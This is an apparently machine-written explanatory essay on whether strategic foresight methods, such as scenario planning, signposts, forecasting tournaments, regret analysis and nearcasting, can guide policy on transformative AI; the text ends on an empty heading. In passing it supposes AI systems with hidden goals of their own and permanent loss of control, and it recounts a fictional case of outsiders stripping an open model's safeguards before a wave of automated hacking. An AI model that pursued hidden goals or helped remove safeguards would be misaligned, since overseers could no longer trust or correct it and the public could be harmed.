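# Can strategic foresight guide decisions about transformative AI?

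## What strategic foresight is and what is asked of it for advanced AI

Strategic foresight is the use of several imagined futures to improve decisions made now. American defence analysts developed its central technique, scenario planning, after the Second World War. Businesses took it up later, and governments now apply it to subjects as different as pandemics, the rise of China and artificial intelligence. Planners describe several possible futures rather than predicting one, ask how a policy would fare in each, and watch for signs of which one is emerging.

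The possible futures for AI differ widely. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, ranging from the mildest, in which progress slows and AI barely lifts economic growth, to the most extreme, in which AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and have hidden goals of their own. A minister deciding on skills policy or data centres this year has to choose before knowing which scenario is closest to what will happen.

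### Transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky proposed this definition in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, and readers have tended to underestimate how large a change it describes. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributes this partly to loose use of the term "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

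Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas older terms such as "artificial general intelligence" refer to abilities, usually by comparison with a human mind. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) prefer the newer term because AI might transform a society without thinking like a person. They also complain that writers use it for very different things. AI could permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. It could spread through every industry, as electricity did, or it could alter human life on the scale of the industrial revolution. In their account, all these cases involve change that no group could practically reverse, even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), a Stanford paper on the economics of transformative AI, adds speed to the definition, requiring a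 transition of that size within a much shorter time. Planners may therefore have little time to observe the change and no chance to correct a mistake afterwards.

### Scenarios, signposts and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. It does not imply that this future is the likely one unless its authors say so. A set of scenarios describes the range of futures that a plan has to cope with.

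In the early nuclear age, nobody had experienced a war between nuclear powers. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force had set up, tried to model one, and the method grew out of their failure. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) recounts that the model left out so many variables that its solution was to send ageing turboprop bombers at the Soviet Union with no bombs on board. The United States lacked the fissile material to arm them, and the aim was simply to swamp the air defences. Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at RAND, proposed using invented case histories instead, which he called "ersatz experience", to stand in for the experience planners lacked.

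Strategic foresight involves watching events as much as imagining futures. A signpost is an observable event or measurement that shows which future is arriving, or that an assumption has failed. American intelligence analysts drew up lists of signposts in the early 1960s, noting for instance that large troop manoeuvres might precede an attack by the communist powers. A trigger is the signpost value at which a stated action or review is due. For example, if a port authority agrees to raise its quays once the tide gauge shows a rise of thirty centimetres, the gauge reading is the signpost and thirty centimetres is the trigger.

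A forecast gives the probability of an event or value in a form that someone can later score. Muehlhauser repeats a forecast from Open Philanthropy that there is at least a 10% chance that somebody develops transformative AI by 2036.

### Risk and uncertainty

The usual argument for imagining futures, rather than only forecasting, goes back to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. An insurer cannot tell whose house will burn, but its records show roughly how many in ten thousand will. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can assemble such a group because the situation is too close to unique.

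Transformative AI seems to involve uncertainty in this sense. There has been only one industrial revolution, and the agricultural revolution mostly came before written records, so we can't estimate a frequency from past transitions. Foresight practitioners say their methods are meant for such situations. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, in *Thinking About Tomorrow*, holds that prediction works when patterns continue and that foresight helps when they break. Scoblic (2020), in *Learning from the Future*, treats the lack of a comparable past case as what makes a situation uncertain, and argues that considering several imagined futures keeps managers from settling too early on one hypothesis. The Government Office for Science also holds that more data cannot resolve uncertainty, and it gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios.

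People who work on AI safety often also want to know which scenarios are most likely, not only which strategies work across them. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks both questions. Likelihood matters because two years' notice of transformative AI calls for different research than a century's notice.

Knight's text is less clear-cut than the division of labour others have built on it. He conceded that in a single case, whether the odds are measurable makes no difference to how a person acts, because the person guesses a number and acts on the guess. He also noticed that one person's judgements across many unlike cases show some regularity when grouped together.

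Forecasting tournaments exploit that regularity. *Managing Geopolitical Risks Through Strategic Foresight* (Scoblic, 2021) describes one, sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community, in which 2,400 volunteers made 400,000 forecasts on 500 questions. The questions had little in common (the euro's exchange rate, the flight of Tunisia's president), but the organisers could give each forecaster a Brier score, which measures the distance between stated probabilities and what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared error on "yes" plus the squared error on "no", so a forecaster who puts 80% on an event that then happens scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The top 2% of forecasters averaged 0.25 in the first year, about what one would get by putting 65% on the right answer every time, and they outperformed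 CIA analysts with access to classified information by 30%.

So people can give useful probabilities for at least some events that have no close precedent. It is less clear how far ahead they can do this. Scoblic and Tetlock's claim that even the best forecasters drift towards random guessing at three to five years seems too firm. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), a draft that discusses Tetlock's earlier book on expert judgement, notes that the book found accuracy falling with distance but had no data bearing directly on whether forecasts beyond three or five years are futile. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) later found that accuracy fell faster on topics where experts had no advantage at short range either.

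### Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal

J. Peter Scoblic, who studies foresight, and Philip Tetlock, best known for scoring experts' predictions, argue that scenarios and forecasts have opposite faults. RAND's scenarios for China in 2050 were "Triumphant", "Ascendant", "Stagnant" and "Imploding", a range that leaves a policymaker to prepare for everything. Vivid stories also mislead, because each added detail makes a story less probable but can make it seem more likely. People may judge a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait more likely than a war with China from any cause.

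Forecasts are too narrow for the questions policymakers ask. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that a naval skirmish kills at least two Americans by December, but a president wants to know how far China will threaten American interests over decades. Nobody can score an answer to that because the question fails Scoblic and Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which requires that a true clairvoyant be able to answer a question without asking what it means. The 2036 forecast about transformative AI has the same problem because, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out, it remains unclear what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to.

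They propose using scenarios to describe the range of possible futures and forecasts to indicate which one is approaching. Planners first write the scenarios, then write a cluster of precise, short-term questions for each, whose answers would tend to differ depending on which future was coming. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions and revise them as news comes in. When events settle a question, the forecasters are scored, and the planners update the scenarios and write new questions. For "Triumphant China", the cluster included whether China would control a particular disputed island on 31 December 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state broadcaster would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. If the odds on the island rose from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know at once, but the forecasts for the whole cluster would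 have to move the same way to justify rethinking American strategy.

This improves on an ordinary watch-list because precise wording prevents disputes about whether an event has happened, and a shift in the forecasts can give warning before it does.

### Two questions from one AI scenario

In "Take-Off", the most extreme scenario from the Government Office for Science, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The United States controls access to them, China is close behind, and safety becomes a secondary priority in the resulting arms race. Two questions that forecasters could score follow fairly directly from this scenario.

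- Will the longest 50% time horizon that METR has published grow by a larger factor during 2027 than it did during 2026?
- Before 1 January 2028, will the US and Chinese governments both sign a document that commits each of them to have its most capable AI models safety-tested before release?

METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The UK office cites a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success as of February 2026. "Take-Off" assumes that progress accelerates, so a "yes" to the time-horizon question would count in its favour. A "no" would be harder to interpret, because it could mean only that METR lacked test tasks long enough to measure such systems. A "yes" to the question about a signed commitment would be strong evidence against an arms race, but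 a "no" would fit several of the five scenarios.

Some invented numbers show how an answer would shift a planner's view. Suppose she gives "Take-Off" a 10% chance, and thinks a "yes" on time horizons is 60% likely if the world is heading for Take-Off and 15% likely if it is not. A "yes" would multiply the odds of Take-Off by four (60/15), raising her probability from 10% to about 31%. A "no" would lower it to about 5%.

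The whole inference from signpost to scenario depends on the 60 and the 15, but forecasters are scored only on how well they predict the "yes". Scoblic and Tetlock know that this link is weak. They cite an analysis of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which showed that diplomats were often bad at judging which events of their own day would matter. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) adds the example of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, whose founding paper journalists ignored in 2012. Scoblic and Tetlock's remedy is to use a diverse cluster of signposts, so that the inference doesn't depend too much on any single one. This should help when the errors are independent, but it will help less if the people who write the questions share a mistaken picture of how AI develops.

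### Planners who are part of the future they plan for

A government that plans for an AI race may make that race more or less likely, an effect called reflexivity. If US officials read "Take-Off" and push American companies to move faster to stay ahead, China may notice and speed up too. If they instead seek an agreement, the scenario may become less likely. Planning for sea-level rise is different, because a port's decision to build a sea wall doesn't affect the height of the tide.

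The parties who matter most here are strategic actors, who each base their choices partly on what they expect the others to do. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time.

| Actor | One decision it faces | Whose reaction matters |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Release a new model now or hold it for more testing | Rivals, who may release first |
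| US government | How tightly to restrict exports of advanced chips | China, which may build its own supply |
| Chinese government | How much to spend on matching American systems | The US, which may tighten controls or speed up |
| Regulators | What evidence of safety to demand before release | Developers, who may delay a launch or go elsewhere |
| Investors | Whether to fund a larger training run before the last has paid off | Other investors, who may pull out or pile in |

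In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) show how each such decision can change the ones that follow. In one of their storylines, a fictional company risks its lead on a last, enormous training run as investors lose confidence. The run succeeds, but rivals poach the company's researchers, and a competitor soon publishes a similar model for anyone to download. Outsiders remove that model's safeguards within weeks. A wave of automated hacking follows, and governments ban the open publication of large models.

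Scoblic lists the ability to influence the future among the basic assumptions of strategic foresight. The difficulty is that several parties are influencing it at once, while watching one another. The UK scenarios address part of this problem by leaving out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against an unchanged background. That is reasonable for a country with limited influence over frontier AI, but an American office could hardly do the same, because American policy is one of the main causes of the race in "Take-Off".

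### Does it predict, does it help, does anyone act?

People who ask whether foresight works may be asking if it predicts the future, improves decisions, or changes what organisations do. Evidence on one of these questions does very little to answer the others.

A set of scenarios can fail to include the future that occurs, though practitioners tend to dismiss the question of prediction because scenarios are not meant as forecasts. All five of the UK scenarios assume that AI keeps improving to 2030, so a future in which it did not would fall outside them. Scoblic quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. One can fairly ask whether the future fell within the range of any set of scenarios and whether any signposts pointed in the right direction.

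Showing that scenarios improve decisions is harder, because it requires a comparison with what the same people would have chosen without them, and because a sensible choice can still turn out badly. A planner may make a robust decision, one that does acceptably well across the range of scenarios, and never learn what harm it prevented. According to Scoblic and Tetlock, forecasters complain that scenario planning lacks consistent evidence for its supposed benefits.

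An outsider can observe whether organisations behave differently. Scoblic, in *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, credits the US Coast Guard's exercises with prompting action in the present, but grants that the returns on such work are difficult to measure. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, judge that the scenarios the oil company Shell wrote after the 1973 oil shock affected the company far more deeply than the more farsighted set that had anticipated the shock.

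With AI, success by one measure can look like failure by another. If a government acts on an early signpost and prevents an arms race, it has changed its behaviour and very probably decided well, but the forecasters who thought the race likely will score poorly.

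## How a range of futures is built and used to test a decision

The simplest way to build a range of futures is to pick the two uncertainties that seem to matter most and draw them as axes. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, did this in *The future of AI*, the 2025 study behind the story of a company that risks its lead on one last training run. The first axis is the speed of progress, which runs from a gradual end, where progress levels off and leaves narrower tools, to a fast end, where AI automates AI research and capabilities grow quickly towards fully autonomous agents. The second is whether one actor dominates development or several compete. The study sorts five scenarios along these axes (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) and gives each two endings.

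A picture with two axes is easy to remember, but it groups very different futures together. Two futures with fast progress and one dominant developer land in the same corner, even if the developer knows how to control its systems in only one of them.

Morphological analysis allows for more uncertainties. The planner lists the parameters that could shape the future, gives each a few possible values, and treats every combination of values as a candidate future. The number of combinations grows very fast. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations, which would take more than eighteen years to review nonstop at one minute each.

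### Cutting the combinations down

In a 2024 essay for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, Katzke estimates that people can reason about at most around four to six parameters without aids. He reviews several attempts to get past this limit. In one, Hua and Belfield studied how well the EU could enforce competition law as AI develops. Their five parameters allowed 486 combinations, so they considered the parameters almost entirely one at a time.

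Katzke objects that this misses how parameters combine. Taken separately, an easy safety problem is better than a hard one, and AI arriving in twenty years may look better than AI arriving in five. But if the safety problem is easy, arrival in five years might be better, because the benefits would come sooner.

Kilian and colleagues started with 14 parameters, which could be combined in 15,116,544 ways. They asked experts to forecast each parameter, then used a computer to find clusters in the answers, which gave them four scenarios. The scenarios can only be as good as those forecasts, yet Katzke recommends using scenarios largely because experts and forecasters have both done badly at predicting AI. Clarke and colleagues kept 26 parameters and drew a diagram of which ones influence which, so that a planner can represent a strategy as a change to one parameter and follow the effects. Katzke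 considers this approach fragile because it depends on getting a lot of early work right, and because a simple diagram probably won't capture how the risks arise.

The Centre for Future Generations also used morphological analysis to build its five scenarios. Its team began with 25 parameters that could change major policy or investment decisions, and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. They dropped job losses, for instance, because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a fairly exact definition. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, so a world in which they double its speed counts the same as one in which they don't help at all.

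Nine yes-or-no questions allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. The team excluded pairs and triplets of answers that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It published four exclusions, each of which may rule out a plausible future.

| What the Centre left out | Its reason | A future that may go with it |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research and no reliable way to align AI with its developers' goals | Alignment matters less while AI is less capable | Widely used agents with the wrong goals do serious damage before AI can do research |
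| A developer a year ahead of all others, a US lead over China of under a year, and no multilateral agreement | These can't all be true while companies lead AI development | A Chinese developer is more than a year ahead |
| Powerful models that anyone can download, without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy | Open models spread power widely and do little harm |
| A US–China arms race without automated AI research | Governments would not treat AI as a security priority without research-driven gains | Each government races because it expects the other to automate research first |

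Excluding the future in which powerful open models don't lead to large-scale misuse could badly distort a policy test, because the Centre says it did not exclude this future for being unlikely. If a government tested a ban on downloadable models against the remaining scenarios, every scenario with powerful open models would also include large-scale misuse, so the ban would look better than it should. The arms-race exclusion is also hard to accept, because governments act on what they expect of each other, and two governments could easily start racing before AI is capable enough to justify it.

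These four rules would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team made most of the remaining cuts by judgement, grouping similar combinations and asking which groups were essential for a policymaker. It settled on about ten stories, partly to avoid overwhelming readers. Twenty outside experts then commented. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but the experts described a long, guarded standoff as another possibility, so the team wrote both endings. It considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it.

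Planners have good reason not to rule out futures early. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) advise against it in *Assumption-Based Planning*, citing an example from their work for the US Army. The disappearance of the military threat in Europe would once have been an obvious future to cut.

### Starting from the plan

Assumption-based planning avoids much of the work of cutting many possible futures down to a few, because it starts with a plan and considers only futures in which something the plan relies on turns out to be false. RAND developed it around the end of the Cold War, when the US Army could no longer plan for a single most likely world. The method has five steps, and an invented example shows how they would work for AI. A government plans to manage dangerous AI through a public institute that tests every frontier model before release.

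1. **List the assumptions.** The institute's plan assumes that companies will hand over their models in time, that dangerous abilities will show up in tests, and that only a handful of companies can train such models.
2. **Find those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.** Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book that takes the method beyond the military, calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success rests heavily on it. It is vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period could break it. The assumption about a handful of companies is both, since the institute can't test a model it has never heard of.
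3. **Set signposts.** The institute might watch for a downloadable model that comes within six months of the best private one on its own tests.
4. **Choose shaping actions**, which try to keep the assumption true. The government could pay developers to keep their most dangerous models private.
5. **Choose hedging actions**, which prepare for its failure. The government could strengthen the computer defences of hospitals and power companies.

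Listing assumptions is harder than it looks, because planners rarely write down what they take for granted. Dewar recalls a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was surprised when the consultants pointed this out, and the market began to fall before the company had finished thinking through a downturn.

A planner can't take every action at once, so Dewar and colleagues give a rule for which ones to consider now. The planner estimates how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning the signposts will give, and how long the action needs to take effect. The action can wait if the warning will be long enough for it to take effect. Without warning, it can wait only if the organisation could still carry it out quickly enough after the assumption fails. Recruiting and vetting expert testers might take eighteen months,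 and a release might come without notice, so the institute should recruit now. It can put off an order that takes a week to draft.

Their best business example comes from Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic. The investment depended on high gas prices, which depended in part on an informal European agreement that limited the Soviet share of the market to 35%. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up and the limit fell. They named Mikhail Gorbachev among the people whose rise would be a sign that this scenario was unfolding. To hedge, Shell worked to cut the platform's cost and declined to buy oil fields at the high prices its competitors were paying. After prices fell, it bought reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier.

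This success story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell and so was describing work he took part in. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan over time proves little unless somebody runs a rival plan alongside it.

Among rivals, a hedge can also be a shaping action. A government that stockpiles chips in case of an AI race gives its rival a reason to start one, which makes the future it least wants more likely. Rivals can also mislead. Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be both clear and genuine, and mention military opponents who send false messages. An AI developer could similarly play down what its unreleased models can do.

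### Switching points and lead times

Adaptive pathways is a method for planning when to change course. The planner sets out several sequences of actions, or pathways, and works out the conditions under which each action would stop being good enough. Those conditions mark the action's switching point, where the plan has to move to another pathway. Deep South Challenge's *Decision making in our Uncertain World* (2023), a New Zealand guide, classes the method as a way of creating plans rather than analysing them, and recommends using at least one method of each kind.

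If a port authority's present quays can cope with up to fifty centimetres of sea-level rise, fifty centimetres is the switching point. If a storm barrier takes ten years to build and the sea rises one centimetre a year, the authority has to start building when its tide gauge shows a rise of forty centimetres. The trigger comes before the switching point by as long as the next action takes.

The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for anything that grows exponentially. Suppose that existing safety rules will be inadequate once some measure of AI capability reaches 160, that the measure doubles every six months, and that a new law takes two years to pass. The measure will double four times in those two years, so legislators have to begin when it is at 10, a sixteenth of that level. Their case will then look weak to almost everyone. Some decisions also permanently rule out other options.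 For example, a government can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas it can later relax a restriction on publishing models.

### Finding the futures that break a plan

Robust decision making, which RAND also developed, uses computers to search for weaknesses that planners might not think of. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the method as a cycle. Decision-makers and analysts first agree on goals, options and uncertainties. The analysts then model each option under many combinations of assumptions, in what Lempert describes as thousands to millions of runs. They search the results for clusters of futures in which an option fails, and use these to improve the options or to judge whether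 a remedy is worth its cost. The improved options then go through the cycle again.

The team at the Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios first, for others to test policies on. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* reverses that order. It starts with a candidate strategy and derives scenarios from the clusters of futures in which that strategy fails, so nobody has to decide beforehand which combinations are worth a policymaker's attention.

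The method needs a model that links decisions to results. Lempert gives Sacramento's 2016 regional transport plan as an example, and transport planners have reasonably good models of traffic and emissions. AI policy has no comparable models. Independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce even the influential models of when very capable AI will arrive, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under researchers' direction. Researchers are even further from having a model of how China would respond to an American licensing law.

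A planner can nevertheless borrow the main measure from robust decision making, which is regret. It is the gap between what a decision yields in a given future and what the best decision for that future would have yielded. *Lecture 04* (2025), a set of course notes that adapts the notation of Lempert and Collins, gives a formula that amounts to

R(a, x) = max U(a′, x) − U(a, x)

where U(a, x) is the value of action a in future x, and the maximum is over all the available actions a′. A cautious planner looks up the largest regret each action could cause and picks the action for which this is smallest.

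### Three decisions and three futures

The numbers in this example are invented. A government can restrict the training of the largest AI models now, wait, or build capacity and watch. The third option means hiring people who can test models, securing the right to inspect them, and preparing restrictions for later use. The government considers three futures: an uncoordinated race, fast progress that governments coordinate, and a plateau. Each cell gives the value of one decision in one future, from 0 to 100.

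| Decision | Uncoordinated race | Coordinated fast progress | Plateau | Largest regret | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 60 | 80 | 20 | 70 | 53 |
| Wait | 0 | 50 | 90 | 60 | 47 |
| Build capacity and watch | 45 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 67 |

Restriction does best in both of the fast futures but badly in a plateau, where the government has given up useful technology to prevent a danger that never came. Its regret there is 90 − 20 = 70. Waiting is the best choice in a plateau, but it is worthless in a race, where its regret is 60. Building capacity is never the best choice, but its regrets are only 15, 5 and 10. A planner who wants to limit her worst regret would choose it, and so would one who thinks the three futures equally likely. This is the kind of robust decision that foresight practitioners hope to find.

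Building capacity is robust only across the futures in the table. If someone adds a fourth, in which progress comes so suddenly that the people monitoring it notice nothing until it is too late, restriction is worth 75 and the other two decisions are worth nothing. The largest regret from building capacity then rises from 15 to 75, while the largest regret from restriction stays at 70, so restriction becomes the cautious choice. This happens even if the planner thinks the sudden future is unlikely, because the regret rule does not use probabilities. Whoever decides which futures to leave out may therefore determine which policy the planner chooses.

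### When the decision moves the odds

So far the government has chosen as a port authority does, with the odds of each future unaffected by its choice. Other governments and companies will see what it does, though, and they may take new testing centres and inspection powers for the beginnings of a national AI programme. If they speed up in response, the odds after building capacity might be 0.7 for the race, 0.1 for coordinated progress and 0.2 for the plateau. Its average is then

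0.7 × 45 + 0.1 × 75 + 0.2 × 80 = 55.

Restriction might have the opposite effect. If it reassures rivals enough that they accept limits of their own, the odds could be 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and its average is

0.1 × 60 + 0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 66.

Restriction now leads by eleven points. But rivals could also treat it as a chance to overtake. If restriction provokes the race, making the odds 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, it averages 54, one point behind building capacity. The payoffs haven't changed, so the ranking depends entirely on how the government thinks others will react. It has to judge their reaction to both measures, because if building capacity provokes nobody and the odds stay equal, it averages 67, which beats restriction even at its best.

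This problem also affects the regret rule, even though the rule doesn't use odds. The rule compares decisions within one future at a time, as though that future would have happened whatever the government decided. Suppose that building capacity causes the race and that restriction would have led to coordination. The table gives building capacity a regret of 15 in the race, because it yields 45 there and restriction would yield 60. But if the government had chosen restriction, it would have received 80 under coordination, so it lost 35 by building capacity.

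A planner can fix the table by replacing the futures with reactions. The columns would then read "rivals speed up whatever we do", "rivals match our restraint" and so on, and each cell would contain the combined result of a decision and the reaction to it. The arithmetic is no harder, but the planner now needs to know how particular governments and companies behave, which she can't learn from technical trends in AI.

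### Measures for any timeline and measures for one

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by a different uncertainty, when transformative AI will arrive. Some measures are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if AI then works on very different principles from today's. For governments, they list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Other measures make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if transformative AI is close, or a wait-and-see approach to employment if it is far off.

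They advise governments to say openly which timeline such a measure depends on and to set triggers for reconsidering it. For example, if AI systems could complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption of a long timeline. Security measures should respond to capabilities AI has demonstrated, even before anyone sells them, whereas help for workers can respond to observed job losses. But unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up, so under the warning-time rule from assumption-based planning, a government has to prepare them before the losses appear.

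Sarma and colleagues conclude that indicators are better used to structure a continuing assessment than to trigger responses automatically or commit anyone in advance. Their reason is that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. Their approach may be realistic, but it removes much of the benefit of an adaptive pathway, which gives no protection if decision-makers reach the switching point and then start debating whether it matters.

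A measure that suits any timeline may still provoke a rival. The RAND report recommends that the United States continuously support research, computing infrastructure and talent, whatever the timeline, to stay in the lead. This advice is robust in the sense that it doesn't depend on a date, but in the table's terms it could move the odds towards a race. The report discusses how forecasts influence behaviour, but its classification of policies doesn't account for how other countries would respond to them.

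### Planning for one near future

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky proposed nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions about AI on the assumption that the key events happen in a world much like today's. He was responding to the problem that many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another, so a planner who takes every theory seriously may find little to recommend.

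His own nearcast concerns an invented company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. They would use familiar methods to train a model on a wide variety of tasks, approving or disapproving of what it does. In this scenario, AI has many new commercial uses but hasn't yet produced explosive economic growth or given anyone a decisive strategic advantage. These details let a planner ask concrete questions, such as which safety measures Magma should try first and when it should deploy the system.

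Karnofsky gives three reasons for imagining transformative AI arriving in a world like the present. Such a world is easier to picture. Early thinking would also help most there, because people would have the least time to react if transformative AI came soon. And planners can repeat the exercise every few years and see how their conclusions change, which gives them some feedback, though he admits it is not very good.

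He concedes that people are arguably poor at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expects any nearcast to look silly in some ways later. The scenario also assumes that a nearly ordinary world is transformed more suddenly than he thinks likely. One reader complained that the name gives nearcasting credibility by association with nowcasting, the estimation of present conditions, which has a track record that nearcasting lacks.

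The nearcast is less useful for decisions among rivals, because Karnofsky supposes that Magma can hold a system back for six to twenty-four months without a competitor deploying a less safe one in the meantime. This makes the safety questions tractable, but it assumes an answer to how rivals behave, which the results in the payoff table depended on. A planner who ran the nearcast again with a competitor three weeks behind would probably reach different advice, and she would again be building a range of futures.

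### Resilience instead of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, prefer policies that don't depend on which future occurs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nobody can put meaningful probabilities on AI catastrophes, and that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Restricting powerful models to a few companies, for instance, concentrates power and leaves society dependent on those companies' safeguards. They recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them, whatever their source. Better computer security, for example, helps against attacks by criminals, foreign states or AI systems.

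Scenario builders can reach similar advice using their own methods. The Centre for Future Generations concludes from its scenarios that downloadable models encourage innovation and prevent concentrations of power, but societies need strong defences against misuse of these models.

The case for resilience depends partly on predictions about how fast AI will change the economy and whether the damage can be repaired. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to notice damage and repair it. Sarma and colleagues point out that if AI instead automated a large share of mental work within a few years, retraining might fail because comparable new jobs might not appear soon enough. Recovery would also be impossible after a permanent loss of control. Like building capacity, resilience does well in the payoff table's three futures and fails in the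 sudden fourth future, for much the same reasons.

One advantage of resilience is that many measures should leave the odds of an AI race roughly unchanged. Repairing a hospital's software, for example, gives no foreign government a reason to speed up its AI programme. This isn't true of every defence, because a country that can withstand cyberattacks may feel freer to launch them, and its rivals will know that.

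## What changes when actors respond to the forecast and to each other

Scenario planners divide an organisation's surroundings in two. The contextual environment consists of forces the organisation can't influence, such as birth rates or the sea level. The transactional environment consists of parties that affect the organisation and that it can affect, such as customers, regulators and rivals. The distinction goes back to a 1965 paper by the social scientists Fred Emery and Eric Trist. Later writers on the method, including Rafael Ramírez, Angela Wilkinson and the former Shell planner Kees van der Heijden, advise writing scenarios about the contextual environment and then working out a strategy for the transactional one.

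The tide is part of a port authority's contextual environment, which it cannot influence, while shipping companies are part of its transactional environment, which it can. AI developments are harder to classify because one actor may have no control over a development that another partly controls.

| Actor | Mostly contextual | Mostly transactional |
|---|---|---|
| Small state | The pace of frontier AI, relations between the US and China | Local firms, allied governments, companies that want to sell there |
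| Superpower | What chip factories can produce in the next year or two | The rival superpower, its own developers, chip suppliers |
| Frontier developer | Total supply of chips and electric power, the state of the wider economy | Other developers, investors, the governments that regulate it |

The standard method suits small states best, and the British scenarios that leave out British policy rely on this. But size is only a rough guide. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government has some control over their supply, which most larger countries have to accept as given.

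Emery and Trist also described how the two environments can merge. In one kind of environment, several similar organisations want the same thing, and each has to allow for the others' countermoves. In another, which they called turbulent, the combined effects of everyone's moves change the environment itself, and no single organisation can predict or control the result. *Strategic Planning in Turbulent Environments* (Ramírez and Selsky, 2016) builds on this theory and contrasts it with approaches to strategy from neoclassical economics.

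The pace of AI development looks turbulent in this sense. Each developer can truthfully say that slowing down alone would not slow the field much, so each treats the pace as something it can't influence. Yet their combined actions largely determine the pace, and three or four of them acting together could change it. A planner who classifies the pace as "contextual" makes a reasonable judgement about one company but leaves out the most important option available to the group.

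### Forecasts that change what they predict

Once the parties in the transactional environment hear a forecast, they can act on it. Suppose that an official body publishes a probability p that AI will cause a disaster within ten years, and that governments take more precautions the higher the figure is. Suppose also that the true probability is then

0.9 − 0.6p.

If the body announces 90%, governments take strong precautions and the true probability falls to 36%. If it announces 36%, they relax and the true probability rises to about 68%. The announcement matches the resulting probability only when p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.9/1.6, or about 56%.

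The body that announced 90% would have an expected Brier score of about 1.04, where lower is better. That is more than twice the 0.5 it would get by always answering 50%. The body that announced 56% would expect to score 0.49. But in this case the 90% forecast would do more good, because it would cut the risk of disaster by twenty percentage points compared with the 56% forecast.

This problem arises in epidemics. A forecast that a disease will spread can prompt drastic public health measures, and *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that the forecast may then look wrong largely because people acted on it. A forecaster could exploit this by always announcing a 100% chance of spread, but governments would presumably start to discount the warnings, and the formula would no longer describe how they react.

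Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. In AI, Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic forecasts to attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones to reduce investment or breed complacency, which may slow it. They also mention that optimistic forecasts signal that regulation is urgent. So announcing an early date for transformative AI could push investors and regulators in opposite directions, and it's hard to know whether the overall effect would be to speed up development or slow it down.

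### When a forecast can still come true as stated

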